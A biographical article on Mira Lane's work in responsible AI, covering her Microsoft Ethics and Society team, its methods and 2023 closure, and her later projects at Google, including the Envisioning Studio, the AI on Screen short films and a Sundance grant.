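# Mira Lane's career in responsible AI at Microsoft and Google

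## From software and design at Microsoft to a post in AI ethics

Mira Lane is a computer scientist, designer and artist who has worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence at large technology companies since about 2017. At Microsoft she led the Ethics and Society team, which the company closed in March 2023. She now works in Google's Technology & Society group. Google's *Mira Lane*, a speaker profile for the company's developer conference, lists her as a senior director there. She has since become a vice president, according to Briefly's *She pitched a new department at Google*. She also started Google's Envisioning Studio, which builds AI prototypes.

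Responsible AI is the industry's term for finding and reducing the harm that AI products may do to people. This work takes place both inside and outside companies, and much of it happens at some distance from the products, in universities, policy offices and advisory boards. Lane worked in product groups, next to the engineers, and she came to the field from building software rather than from philosophy or law. She brought with her a method called human-centered design, which means designing a product from the needs and reactions of the people it affects.

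Lane herself is the main source on how she moved from software and design into AI ethics. She told the story at least twice while at Microsoft. Nicole Halmi interviewed her for *Role Models in AI*, a series from AI4ALL, a nonprofit that runs AI summer programs for high school students. Sam Charrington interviewed her for the TWIML AI podcast episode *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* (2019). By the time that episode came out, Lane was a Partner Director, a senior leadership grade at Microsoft below corporate vice president.

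### Mathematics, software and a messaging patent

Lane grew up in Canada. Her mother has a master's degree in mathematics, and her father, whom she described to Halmi as something between an engineer and a mad scientist, pushed her toward computer science because he thought the future lay there. She took her bachelor's degree at the University of Waterloo, which teaches computer science out of its mathematics department, so she got a grounding in both. Speaking to Charrington years later about the computer scientists who graduate each year, she said that "none of us have taken an ethics class." She was including herself, though the claim is surely too strong for every graduate.

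After Waterloo she worked as a developer, a program manager (the person who decides what a piece of software should do and coordinates the people building it) and a designer. She listed these jobs to Charrington without giving dates, products or employers. According to patent records, she was working on office communication software by May 2015, when the earliest applications behind a family of Microsoft patents were filed.

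*Unified messaging platform and interface for providing inline replies* (Lane, Brasket and colleagues, 2020) starts from a complaint about office email. The sender of a message has to guess who will want to read it. If the guess is wrong, people forward the message, the conversation splits, and members of the same team end up with different information. The inventors wrote that instant messaging and Microsoft's own Yammer, Skype and SharePoint had filled some of the gaps, but had also given people more places to look.

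Their remedy is a single platform organized around teams or projects, and it includes inline replies. The software scans a message to work out its structure and locate each element of the text. When the reader selects an element, say the third question in a list of five, a text box opens there, inside the message. The reader types an answer, and the reply goes out with the answer under the question, so the team can work from one shared version of the message instead of a chain of copies. Lane and colleagues also provided for recipients who do not have the software. The system checks which messaging applications are on the recipient's device and converts the message into a form that one of them can display. If there are several, it picks the one with the highest priority, and it can rank them by how often the person uses each.

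This patent, US 10,606,926, is a continuation, meaning that it builds on an earlier application. Lane had long since changed fields when the patent office granted the original in February 2019, four days after TWIML AI released its episode with her on AI ethics. Patent Leaderboard's *Mira Lane*, a tally of her patents for 2020, also lists US 10,846,459, on "user callouts", which notify a colleague who is named in a message. *Unified messaging platform for providing interactive list objects*, a related application by Baca Del Rosario, Lane and colleagues (2016), extended the platform to lists. These records show the kind of software Lane was designing in 2015, but not which Microsoft product, if any, it went into, because a company can patent a design that it never sells. She named no product from those years to either interviewer.

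### Three months of art

Every few years, Lane told Charrington, she takes a break from work to reflect and learn something new. On one of these sabbaticals, "a few years" before they spoke, she spent three months making art. She had been a printmaker and painter, and she taught herself to shoot and edit video, aiming to make something good enough for a festival to accept. She says she won a few festivals. She also used the sabbatical to think about her job, and one of her two accounts of entering AI begins there.

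Lane also gained some direct experience of the technology through her art. She had come across generative adversarial networks, or GANs, then a fairly new technique. A GAN consists of two neural networks: one produces images or text, and the other judges whether each product resembles the examples in a training set. The two train together, and over time the first becomes good at producing work that the second accepts. Lane persuaded some Microsoft researchers to help her build such a system and train it on her own artwork. She told Halmi that the resulting pictures were new but felt like her work. She would never have shown one as a finished piece, but she liked the system as a companion that gave her something to start from. With Charrington, she framed the project as a question of whether AI could complement an artist "or even replace" one.

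She drew a more general lesson from this, telling Halmi that artists play with a technology to find out what it can do and how someone could exploit it. She made almost the same point to Charrington about product design, saying that designers who practice human-centered design usually ask about the ideal user but not about how somebody might use the product in ways its makers never intended. The habit of looking for a tool's limits is about as useful in ethics review, which she turned to next, as it is in video art.

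### Two accounts of one job

The *Role Models in AI* interview is undated, but it very probably comes from the winter of 2017–18, when the series was running. Halmi invited readers to come back for new interviews on Wednesdays "this winter." In AI4ALL's *News and Stories*, a running list of the nonprofit's posts, other interviews from the series appear before and after an announcement about 2018 summer programs. That announcement mentions a student's prize at the NIPS machine learning conference of December 2017, so AI4ALL wrote it after the conference. The podcast came out on 22 February 2019, but Lane must have recorded it in 2018, because she said Microsoft's Build conference, a spring event, had taken place "earlier this year." The two accounts are therefore perhaps a year apart, or less.

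In the account she gave Halmi, Lane was at first interested in how AI might affect creative people, and "about a year ago" she had written an internal paper on technology and artists. She sent it to a few vice presidents. One, who was starting a new business group within Microsoft's AI and Research organization, asked her to run his design team. She agreed on condition that the job covered ethics as well as design.

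In the version she gave Charrington, Lane looked during her sabbatical at where technology was going, how people talked about it and how it affected society. She felt "really unsettled" and decided to get into AI. Back at Microsoft, she asked around for a role and found an opening in the AI and Research group, which needed a design manager. As in the other account, she accepted on the condition that the work include ethics. This version doesn't mention the paper or the vice president, and the other leaves out the sabbatical.

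In both accounts, she was already at Microsoft, the opening was a design job in the same organization, and ethics became part of the job because she insisted on it. The dates also fit. Microsoft (2016) announced the AI and Research Group on 29 September 2016, with more than 5,000 people under Harry Shum, a veteran of its research and search engineering. A paper written about a year before the winter of 2017–18 would have reached the vice presidents a few months after the announcement, when new units inside the group were still looking for managers.

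The accounts differ on her motive and on who made the first move. She told Halmi that an offer came to her, but told Charrington that she began a search. Both can be true, because sending an unsolicited paper on AI to several vice presidents is one way of asking around, and Lane may have left the paper out when she shortened the story for a podcast. Most likely, she took the sabbatical, came back wanting to work on AI, wrote the paper about the part of the subject she knew best, and got an offer from one of its readers. Lane has not told it in that order, so this is a reconstruction, but nothing in either interview contradicts it. It also fits the "scrappy history of starting things" that she later claimed in a remark to Business Insider, which Briefly relays.

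Her motive is harder to settle. She could have been both worried about society and curious about artists, and her accounts differ partly because Halmi asked how she had become interested in AI, while Charrington asked how a video artist had ended up in AI ethics. Still, the version she gave Charrington is neater, with concern about technology leading to a job in ethics. She gave it when ethics was her whole job, in a podcast series on AI for the benefit of society that Microsoft sponsored. The version she gave Halmi is closer to the events and more detailed, and is probably the better guide to how the offer came about. It doesn't explain why someone whose paper was about artists made ethics a condition of accepting, but the unease she described to Charrington would.

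Lane did not name the vice president. It may have been Gurdeep Singh Pall, based only on matching dates and titles. According to RCPmag's *Microsoft Forms AI Research Group* (2016), he was leaving the Skype and Lync product teams for an unspecified new role just as the AI group was being formed. By the time of Microsoft's *Transforming your business with AI* (2017), he was corporate vice president for Business AI, which is close to the name of the organization that Lane joined.

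### The condition, and the first job

Lane worded the condition slightly differently to Halmi and to Charrington. She told Halmi that she would take the job only if it included "the ethics group as well as the design group," which could suggest that somebody had already planned an ethics group. But she added that she had wanted to create a discipline around ethics, to think through the implications of AI and make the organization more accountable for what it built. She spoke to Charrington of creating a spot for ethics. On balance, she seems to have been asking for something new in that part of the company. Microsoft did have other people working on the subject by the time of the first interview. Lane told Halmi that it had set up a broad ethics board, and recommended that most companies do the same.

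She gave Charrington a practical reason for pressing the point then. The group's job was to turn AI research into products, and research had come so close to engineering that a new technique could reach the market fairly quickly, which left less time to notice problems. She wanted the group to make what she called responsible innovation a formal practice from the start, with engineers asking how a product could do harm while they built it. As a candidate for a design job, she was in a fair position to ask for this, since the vice president needed a manager and the new group had few established habits to change.

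Her first title was Director of Design & Ethics in Artificial Intelligence for Business. Her group handled all of that organization's design and ethics work, which she described to Halmi as varied. Its members produced design material and visual work for AI products and considered how the technology might affect the people and societies using it. They also looked outside Microsoft for new business that AI might open up, and were free to try odd, experimental ideas for using it creatively. So the same people who were to raise doubts about a product were also helping to find and design the next one. This gave them access to decisions that an outside reviewer would lack, but also a stake in the products going ahead. Lane did not raise this tension with Halmi.

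Lane told Halmi that the key question was how to make the design, development and training of AI systems transparent, which meant understanding the underlying data and how the resulting algorithms might affect the communities that encountered them. She wanted the industry to talk publicly, with "brutal honesty," about where companies were deploying AI, who gained from it and who was being exploited. She also wanted a wider debate about moral values, with some clear path for dealing with disagreement. She described her group's responsibilities to Halmi but gave no example of a product it had changed. By February 2019, her title no longer included the word "design," and she was Partner Director for Ethics and Society.

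## Leading Ethics and Society at Microsoft, and what became of the team

Lane's design-and-ethics group became Ethics and Society in about April 2018. Arathi Sethumadhavan, the team's head of user research, gave that date in autumn 2020 on a data podcast, PolicyViz's *Episode #185*. She said her manager had previously led a similar team called "Biz AI and Ethics." She did not name the manager, but it was almost certainly Lane, whose earlier title included "Artificial Intelligence for Business." In Byford and Young's *The business of AI ethics with Josie Young* (2021), Josie Young, a program manager on the team, credited Lane with setting it up "in like 2017 maybe," probably counting from the earlier group.

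By late 2020 the team had about 30 people and belonged to Microsoft's cloud and AI business. Sethumadhavan listed user researchers, designers, project managers and engineers on the team. *Responsible innovation*, a Microsoft essay whose author writes as the leader of Ethics and Society, Lane's post, also mentions psychologists and ethicists. Sethumadhavan has a doctorate in human factors psychology and had worked on aviation and medical devices before moving to AI. Lane's part of the company built speech, language and vision technology, so her staff worked beside the people making products that had to recognize voices and faces.

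### Five components, four of them named

Lane gave her fullest account of the team's method in the TWIML AI interview. Microsoft sponsored the series, but Charrington still raised some awkward points. He complained that technology vendors like to say they only make the guns and don't shoot them. Lane said she had much the same reaction. In her view, a responsible company knows how people could misuse its tools and designs them to prevent it.

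Lane modeled responsible innovation on computer security, where engineers use threat modeling to work out how an attacker might break or overload a system before anyone tries. Responsible innovation was meant to do the same for harm to people and communities, and Lane said it had "five big components." The first is anticipating what others might do with a technology, including building it into a larger system. The second is reflection, in which a team examines its own biases and its motives for making the technology. The third is bringing in people with different backgrounds, especially those who would object to the project, and welcoming their objections. The fourth is building deliberately, in line with stated principles, of which Microsoft has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusion, transparency, and accountability.

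She then moved on to company culture without naming a fifth component. The missing component is more likely to be responsiveness, or changing course as new facts come in, than culture, which she described as what the whole framework comes down to. Academic writers on responsible innovation usually list four practices (anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness), and Lane's first three match theirs. Sethumadhavan also told PolicyViz that teams have to "respond to new knowledge as it emerges." But this is a guess, and the *Responsible innovation* essay has no five-part list that could confirm it.

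Lane's bigger worry was that a framework discussed only by "small pockets" of people would do little for a company of Microsoft's size. She wanted every engineer to ask who would use a product and what could go wrong. At all-hands meetings, her group had people who demonstrated a technology also show how it could do harm. Lane had found that designers lacked the vocabulary to argue with engineers about AI. Her group ran a quarterly two-day workshop on deep learning for designers, who coded in Python and acted out a simple neural network. Engineers attended as well.

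### A one-star review

The team's card game, Judgment Call, was another way of making criticism acceptable. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) describes it as using value sensitive design, which starts from the values of the people a technology affects, and design fiction, which explores a technology through invented stories and objects. Lane is not an author of the paper.

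According to *Judgment Call The Game*, UXP2's guide to the method, players begin a round by choosing a real or fictional product and listing its stakeholders, including people it affects only indirectly and people it leaves out. They then draw cards that give them a star rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle. Each player writes the product review that their stakeholder might leave, and the group discusses the results.

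Lane gave Charrington the example of a voice recognition system, with a woman in a car as the stakeholder and a rating of one star. The woman would probably write that she had to yell a lot and the system still didn't recognize her. Her complaint points to an engineering problem, since Lane said developers had not tuned most such systems for a diverse range of speakers. The rating card is clever because a player who draws one star has to find something wrong, so nobody has to volunteer to criticize a colleague's work.

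The reviews are fiction, though, written by people who work in technology, and Microsoft warned in the essay that the game does not replace proper user research. The team published two other exercises alongside the game. In Harms Modeling, a product team considers four kinds of harm: injury, denial of important services, violation of human rights, and damage to social and democratic structures. It then rates each by factors such as severity and likelihood. Community Jury addresses the limits of imagination more directly by bringing in people whom a product would affect. They question its makers and work on solutions with them, under a neutral moderator, for at least an hour and a half.

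### The meeting room and the synthetic voice

Most of the team's work was confidential, but Lane could talk about one product, a meeting-room device, because Microsoft had shown it at its 2018 Build conference. The device recognizes who is present and transcribes what they say. Lane told Charrington that, as a manager, she loved the idea of a machine that captured the action items. Her team asked how it might affect different people, including introverts, women and minorities, and interviewed people about it.

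The interviews confirmed earlier findings that people behave differently when a device is monitoring the room, and that the effect is larger for women, minorities and junior staff. Some may talk less, particularly with a manager present. Lane did not say how many people were interviewed or how large the effect was. She said the team was not sure whether the change made meetings better or worse.

Her group took the findings to the product team and pressed for a design that put privacy first and let people opt in. Because meetings differ, the ethics staff worked with the engineers and drew up several designs for them to try out and combine, rather than giving them a fixed set of rules. In a brainstorming session, for example, it hardly matters who said what, but a team about to ship a product needs to know who promised to do which task. Charrington admitted that his first instinct would have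 been to hide the device so that nobody felt watched, and Lane used this to argue that first reactions are often wrong. She did not say which of the options Microsoft adopted.

The outcome is much clearer for Custom Voice, a service that builds a synthetic voice from recordings of a real one. Sethumadhavan told PolicyViz that 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances were enough to create a voice that could say things the speaker never had. Her researchers talked to voice actors, whose jobs it threatened, and to people with speech impairments, who could benefit from it. They also studied how to tell listeners that a voice was artificial. The team advised against using a very lifelike voice in some settings, such as 911 calls, where a caller might assume that a human-sounding agent had human abilities.

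Microsoft restricted the service to companies it had vetted and required them to confirm that they had the voice actors' written consent. One company asked to recreate the voices of dead people, according to a Brown Alumni Magazine profile of Sharon Lo, the team's product manager. Lo's team refused because the dead could not have known this would ever be possible. These accounts come from the team's own members, but they are the strongest evidence that Lane's approach could change a product, because customers had to meet the restrictions and the ethics staff did more than advise.

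### Datasheets, starting with the minimum

Lane's group also worked on the data behind such products. Timnit Gebru and others, some of them at Microsoft, had proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document recording how people collected the data, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Lane compared it to a nutrition label. She saw an immediate use for it inside Microsoft, where groups often wanted data that other groups had gathered. Those who wanted the data needed to know what was in it and whether they had the right to use it, and the people who could have explained might have left.

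Because the published specifications were long, her group picked out the core pieces and began building those into Microsoft's engineering systems, leaving versioning and custom fields for later. It spent much of its time on an earlier step, reviewing how the company collected its speech, language and vision data. Lane did not tell TWIML AI which parts of the datasheet the group chose.

Charrington said that several companies had published such schemes but none had yet publicly applied one to its own services. Lane answered that Microsoft was preparing to say what its facial recognition service was and was not good for. She could describe only work in progress on datasheets.

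### Why a company needs both levels

Charrington asked where this kind of work should sit in a company. Lane said that it "needs to live everywhere," which she admitted was a terrible answer. More usefully, she added that Microsoft had an advisory board at the corporate level, which appears in the transcript as the "ether board." This is the Aether committee. Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, according to *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website. It is very likely the ethics board that Lane had recommended to other companies when she spoke to Halmi.

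A board like this can set values and guidelines, but Lane argued that it can't work alone. A company that has only the corporate level risks producing "PR speak." If it has only teams among the engineers, each will solve its own problems in its own way, and the results may not amount to company principles. With both, the engineering team tries the principles on real products and reports where they fail. It also reports problems the board hasn't thought of, which the board can turn into broader rules. She called the arrangement an experiment that had been productive so far.

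In 2019, Aether helped form another corporate-level body at Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI. Young told Byford in February 2021 that the Office set policy and standards, Aether's working groups informed the company about new problems and possible solutions, and Ethics and Society showed product teams how to apply the principles to what they were building.

Lane also had to persuade those teams that the work was worth their time. She told Charrington that colleagues rarely raised profit as an objection and mostly asked how to do the work, but that some teams "maybe don't enjoy being with us." She preferred to argue that a speech system that recognizes women's speech as well as men's is a better product. She later returned to this theme in EqualAI's *Mira Lane (Microsoft): Can compassion lead to better AI?*, an episode about changing the perception of responsible AI "from a tax to a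 value-add."

The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study of Microsoft written with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, gave this view some outside support. In *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*, Green and Lim drew from it the lesson that responsible products are better products, citing Custom Neural Voice as one example. They credited Judgment Call and Community Jury with helping product teams build empathy for people the industry tends to overlook. Their evidence is thin, however. They pointed to features such as speech consent and said that without the company's ethics processes, the products "might have been designed in a less responsible way," a plausible claim that they did not support with measurements.

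Green and Lim described Microsoft's structure as a hub with spokes. The hub consisted of Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and a third group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, which helped engineers use responsible AI tools. The spokes were "Champs," experts throughout the company who advised their colleagues. Green and Lim praised Ethics and Society's games but did not include the team in this structure, and they did not mention Lane.

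### From thirty people to none

Microsoft laid off the team two years later. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023) is the main account of the layoffs, drawing on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. It does not name Lane, so there is no basis for attributing any of the warnings or objections below to her.

Ethics and Society peaked at roughly 30 people in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, with most of the others moving elsewhere in Microsoft. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told the staff that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and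 that these were significant. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. He told them the team was not going away but "evolving," with more of the work moving into individual product teams.

The remaining staff found they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, Montgomery told them in a video meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of layoffs affecting 10,000 employees. One team member told Platformer that the decision exposed both the business and people to risk.

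The team had spent part of its last year on Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written prompts. In a memo, the team's researchers reported that prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They thought it likely that few artists had agreed to the use of their work as training data, and they objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they generated. They suggested blocking the names of living artists or setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for that name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had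 led to further work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts may be accurate, since the company could have made changes that the memo had not proposed.

Microsoft said of the closure that over six years it had added people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. By this account, both of Lane's levels survived, and the lower one had moved even closer to the engineers. That move was roughly what she had wanted when she spoke of getting every engineer to ask the questions. The staff saw it differently. One former employee said colleagues used to read the Office's principles and not know how they applied, and that "our job was to show them."

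The disagreement is partly about the team's position in the company. Lane had described it as the engineering level, which it was from Aether's point of view. To the product teams, it was a shared group from outside, and Montgomery called it a "central hub." Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that Microsoft's ethics effort was probably not stable in the long term "without having the extra team that was in the center." So there had been three layers, and Microsoft removed the middle one. Ethics staff inside a product team are close to the work, but they may find it harder to object to a launch when their own managers are responsible for shipping it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes the Office of Responsible AI as also working closely with product and engineering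 teams, so its role is not limited to policy.

Lane's model explained well how principles and products could inform each other, but she did not tell Charrington who should decide when the ethics team and the business disagreed. With Custom Voice, Microsoft accepted limits on who could buy the service. If the employees' account is right, it rejected the two main limits the team proposed for Image Creator two years later, when it was under pressure to release OpenAI's models. The team's place among the engineers had let it influence products early, but it also meant that an executive who had been told to ship products quickly decided whether the team survived.

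## At Google: Technology & Society, the Envisioning Studio and films about AI

GeekWire reported in 2023 that Lane had left Microsoft after 18 years to become a senior director on Google's technology and society team. Her last post at Microsoft was partner director in Ethics and Society. GeekWire doesn't give an exact date for the move, so it is unclear whether she left before or after Microsoft closed her old team in March 2023.

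Her reason for leaving is unclear too. GeekWire quoted a LinkedIn post in which Lane wrote that Ethics and Society began by acknowledging that people who develop advanced technologies take on a moral responsibility. She called the team "a vessel for aspiration and standing up for human dignity." She wrote about it in the past tense, which would fit if the team no longer existed, but people leaving a job tend to write that way anyway. The October 2022 cuts are an obvious explanation, but Lane did not give them as her reason in the lines GeekWire quoted, and after 18 years she may just have wanted a change.

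The notice fills a gap in her earlier career. Lane had worked on Bing, MSN, food and drink apps and Microsoft Teams, the company's workplace chat program. The messaging platform in her 2015 patent applications grouped conversations by team and project. It sounds much like Teams, and the patents probably came out of that work. Her eighteen years at Microsoft would have begun in about 2005.

### The group she joined

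Technology & Society grew around a post that Google created in January 2022 for James Manyika, a computer scientist and roboticist who had spent 28 years at the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Engadget's *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society*, he was to study the effects of technology and shape the company's views on subjects such as AI, the future of work and sustainability. He reported to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Engadget noted that Google was then facing antitrust lawsuits, tougher regulation and protests over its treatment of employees, and suggested that a better-informed executive might make a backlash less likely.

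AI ethics was one of the sorest subjects. In 2020, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics group with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had proposed the datasheets that Lane's group tried to build into Microsoft's engineering systems. Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, traced the firing to a paper that Google refused to let Gebru's team publish, on the dangers of large language models. Critics warned that these models pick up stereotypes from their training text, can fool people into thinking they are talking to a person, and take a great deal of energy to train. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and Pichai apologized, but months later the company dismissed Mitchell too.

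Manyika, who was not at Google when it fired Gebru, told Kahn that the circumstances of her departure were unfortunate and that the company could perhaps have handled it differently. He disagreed with those who wanted to stop building the models, saying this would deprive people of real benefits such as machine translation for Luganda and Quechua, which have little written material online. He also complained of an "asymmetry" in how people pass quickly over technology's benefits and dwell on its drawbacks, and Lane later said something similar about films.

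When Kahn spoke to Manyika in September 2022, Google's ethics and responsible AI teams reported to Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering in the research division. If they still did when Lane arrived, she joined a different branch of the company from the people whose work most resembled her old job. The two branches may have become less separate since then. By June 2026, Manyika was senior vice president for research and labs as well as for technology and society, according to *James Manyika*, Nuwer's (2026) interview with him for Scientific American.

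### Dialogues

Part of Lane's new job was to hold public conversations. In Google's video series Dialogues on Technology and Society, company executives talk with well-known outsiders. Manyika appears more often than Lane. He is in six of the nine numbered episodes listed in cotalks.dev's *Dialogues on Technology and Society*, with guests such as the columnist Thomas Friedman and the musician will.i.am, and she is in two. The series continued after those nine episodes, and Google's *Walter Isaacson on curiosity and creativity in the AI age* (2026) announced a new episode on 19 November.

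Lane's first guest was Refik Anadol, a media artist who turns large collections of data into moving images. The Museum of Modern Art in New York had shown his *Unsupervised* for most of a year. In Google's *A conversation with Refik Anadol on creativity and AI*, Lane explained that Anadol treats data as his raw material and AI as a "thinking brush." She had liked something similar about the image generator she trained on her own artwork at Microsoft. Writing as an artist herself, she said she cared deeply that new tools help creative people and society thrive.

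Her post does not mention artists who object when companies train models on their work without asking. Researchers on her old team had raised that complaint about Bing Image Creator in 2022. Anadol was not the most likely person to press that complaint, since he was a former artist in residence at Google and already used these methods. Lane's other guest, in March 2024, was the photographer Ami Vitale. In *AI & Social Good*, Vitale remembered a conversation about how much hearing stories of hope can help people.

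### A proposal of three-quarters of a page

In the Anadol post, Lane said she was leading the Envisioning Studio. The Anadol episode came before the one with Vitale, so Google must have accepted her proposal for the studio within about a year of her arrival.

She later explained how she had pitched it in a Business Insider interview that Briefly excerpts. She wrote about three-quarters of a page, knowing that the leader who would read it had no time for an essay or a full proposal. She advised others to keep a pitch short, build it around a problem and fit it to the reader. She also told them to get used to rejection and not to treat an idea as part of who they are, because people have to be willing to hear "no."

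Lane's Microsoft paper to executives on technology and artists had already helped her get one job, but at Google she proposed the whole department. The interview leaves out the most useful part of the story, which is the problem she wanted to solve with her page and what she promised to do about it.

According to Briefly, the studio is a lab for AI prototypes. Lane's description in the Anadol post is broader and vaguer. She wrote that the studio brings artists, storytellers, philosophers, social scientists and policy thinkers together with technologists to imagine what new technologies might do for society and to help develop them responsibly. Neither source names a prototype, so it is hard to judge the studio by what it has built. Its mix of professions resembles that of Ethics and Society. Lane has not described reviewing products for possible harm as part of her work at Google, though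 such reviews may happen without being made public.

### AI on Screen

The best-documented project that Lane has spoken for at Google is AI on Screen, a short film program the company announced in April 2025 with Range Media Partners, a talent management and production firm. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* describes a plan to commission original stories about people and AI, in any genre, over the next 18 months. Range's production division would help develop and make the films. Google hoped to turn some of the shorts into features and invited filmmakers to send ideas to Range. It said it wanted stories about the "emotional and ethical dilemmas" of living with intelligent machines.

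It began with two films. In "Sweetwater," written by Sean Douglas, a man visits his childhood home and meets an AI hologram of his dead mother, a celebrity. Douglas's father, the actor Michael Keaton, directed the film and played the son. In "Lucid," written and directed by Sammi Cohen, a couple who want to escape a suffocating life risk everything on a device that lets them share dreams. Google promised a wide variety of voices, but Range represented the writers of both films.

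Lane was a senior director when the program began and had become a vice president by late May, when the Los Angeles Times interviewed her about it. Slashdot's *Google Tries Funding Short Films Showing 'Less Nightmarish' Visions of AI* quotes long passages from that story. The films would run 15 to 20 minutes, and Google wanted to fund many more but had set no target. Lane said that the company was not pushing its products in the films and that the filmmakers were not using AI to make them.

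She argued for the program by saying that films about technology are "overwhelmingly characterized by a dystopian perspective," a remark from the same interview quoted in Film Stories' *Google launches 'AI on screen' initiative*. She thought films should treat AI with more nuance, and she wanted more human stories about what living alongside it would be like and what dilemmas would come up. She offered no count of films, and her claim is probably too sweeping. Google's own announcement opens with a fond memory of the communicators in *Star Trek*, which is not a dystopian picture of technology. Her claim holds up better for films about AI, at least the best-known ones. The newspaper's examples were *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*, and even Steven Spielberg's gentler *A.I.* has a dark side.

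### Favorable publicity

Several writers thought Google was simply buying better publicity. Newcombe gave her Gizmodo article the bluntest title, *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*. Most of the article is about 100 Zeros, a different venture with Range through which Google looks for film and television projects to fund. Drawing on Business Insider's reporting, Newcombe wrote that Google wanted filmmakers to adopt its technologies and young people to think better of its products. She cited AI on Screen as a second example. Range is a partner in both, but the evidence about 100 Zeros does not show what Lane's program was for.

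Newcombe, citing LinkedIn, also wrote that Lane's work was about how Google could "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives." If those are Lane's own words, they go further than her call for nuance, because setting out to combat such stories means having already decided there are too many of them. SiliconANGLE (2025), paraphrasing Lane's interview with Variety, likewise reported that the shorts were meant to promote a positive view. The one line Newcombe quotes from that interview, about films as a chance to show how people want to coexist with AI, appears almost word for word in Google's announcement, so it was evidently prepared text and reveals little about what Lane would say unprompted.

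Film Stories made a milder version of the charge, writing that Google wanted everyone to stop worrying about AI. It said "Sweetwater" sounded like an episode of *Black Mirror*, the bleak television series about technology, without the cynicism. It also quoted Sean Douglas, who may be the best source on what Google asked for. He said the company was looking for stories that were not "doomsday tales about AI," and described them as "middle-ground stories" that were not overly positive.

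Douglas's account supports part of each side's case. Google did not ask him for an advertisement, but it ruled out one kind of ending before anyone had written a script, so it did not leave the question open. Judgment Call, the card game from Lane's Microsoft team, made room for one-star reviews, but as Douglas understood it, Google did not want a similarly negative film.

Google also had good reason to care how people saw AI. The Los Angeles Times story pointed out that public distrust could hurt technology companies in jury trials. The newspaper's *Hollywood isn't ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) described the film program as an effort to help the technology with its "massive public relations problem." Lane's answer that the films contain no Google products addresses only the charge of product placement. A company that sells AI benefits if people fear AI less, even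 if its products don't appear in the films.

The films' plots make poor propaganda because neither flatters the technology much. One begins with grief and the other with two people desperate to get away from their lives. Google's *AI on Screen premiere*, a report on the first showing of "Sweetwater" at Cinema Village in New York, says that the son in the film has to reckon with his mother's "digital afterlife" and his own unresolved grief. It connects the film to a growing practice of making "generative ghosts," AI versions of people who have died.

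In the harshest review, Book and Film Globe's *Google's AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*, William Schwartz called the film "AI agitprop" but didn't think it was bad. He found it sentimental and thought the AI was mostly a device for telling a family story. The hologram is slightly glitchy, and it knows nothing about what the mother and son did together when no camera was present, a limit that a film meant to sell AI could have left out.

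Schwartz also made a criticism more telling than the word "agitprop," because it concerns what the film makes look normal. In "Sweetwater," an obsessed fan has apparently built the AI version of the mother, and her son takes it in stride. Schwartz suggested that a real family might get angry and start suing. Lane's old team had refused a request to recreate dead people's voices because the dead could not have consented, but "Sweetwater" starts after somebody has ignored that objection. On Schwartz's account, the film focuses more on how the son feels than on whether the fan had any right to build the AI version.

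The film had a small audience for a piece of publicity. Schwartz wrote in January 2026 that it had played only limited engagements in December, mostly for likely Academy voters, had missed the shortlist for the live-action short Oscar, and had no streaming release planned. Google had expected to release "Lucid" in 2025 as well, and at the premiere of "Sweetwater" it said the second film was "coming soon." It is unclear what happened to "Lucid" after that. The program's 18 months ended in about October 2026, and there is little record of its results beyond one finished short. Newcombe and SiliconANGLE both reported a goal of two feature films, but neither short is known to have become a feature.

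### Money for Sundance

Lane made her next film announcement on 20 January 2026, writing in *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* (Lane, 2026) that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, would give the institute $2 million to teach filmmakers about AI. Sundance, which supports independent film, would work with two similar organizations, The Gotham and Film Independent. The money comes from a larger Google.org fund for teaching AI skills to Americans.

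The partners are to set up an AI Literacy Alliance, write a free online curriculum, and start a fellowship for filmmakers who want to experiment with the technology. They will also hold discussions in the film community and publish case studies and standards. Lane said the target was to teach basic AI skills to more than 100,000 artists. That works out to no more than $20 per artist, so the program can hardly offer most of them much more than an online course.

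She called the effort "community-led," and Sundance does have a substantial role, including helping artists agree on values that protect human creativity. But Google has an interest in the result. The training includes scholarships for Google's own courses, and the same post promotes Flow, Google's AI filmmaking tool. Filmmakers who take the free courses may well go on to use Google's products. They may also learn enough to argue with the company about them, if Sundance and its partners use the freedom Lane says they have.

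The post also shows how far her film work had moved beyond AI on Screen, which she described as films "about AI, not made with AI." Google had given filmmakers early access to Flow and changed its interface in response to their feedback. It had also worked with Primordial Soup, the director Darren Aronofsky's company, on the film *Ancestra*. Google developed ways to keep a character looking the same from shot to shot and to copy complicated camera movements so that the film's director, Eliza McNitt, could carry out her ideas. In this case, at least, artists' demands changed a technology, which is close to what Lane had said the studio was for. But she used "we" throughout to mean Google and did not say what her own staff had contributed.

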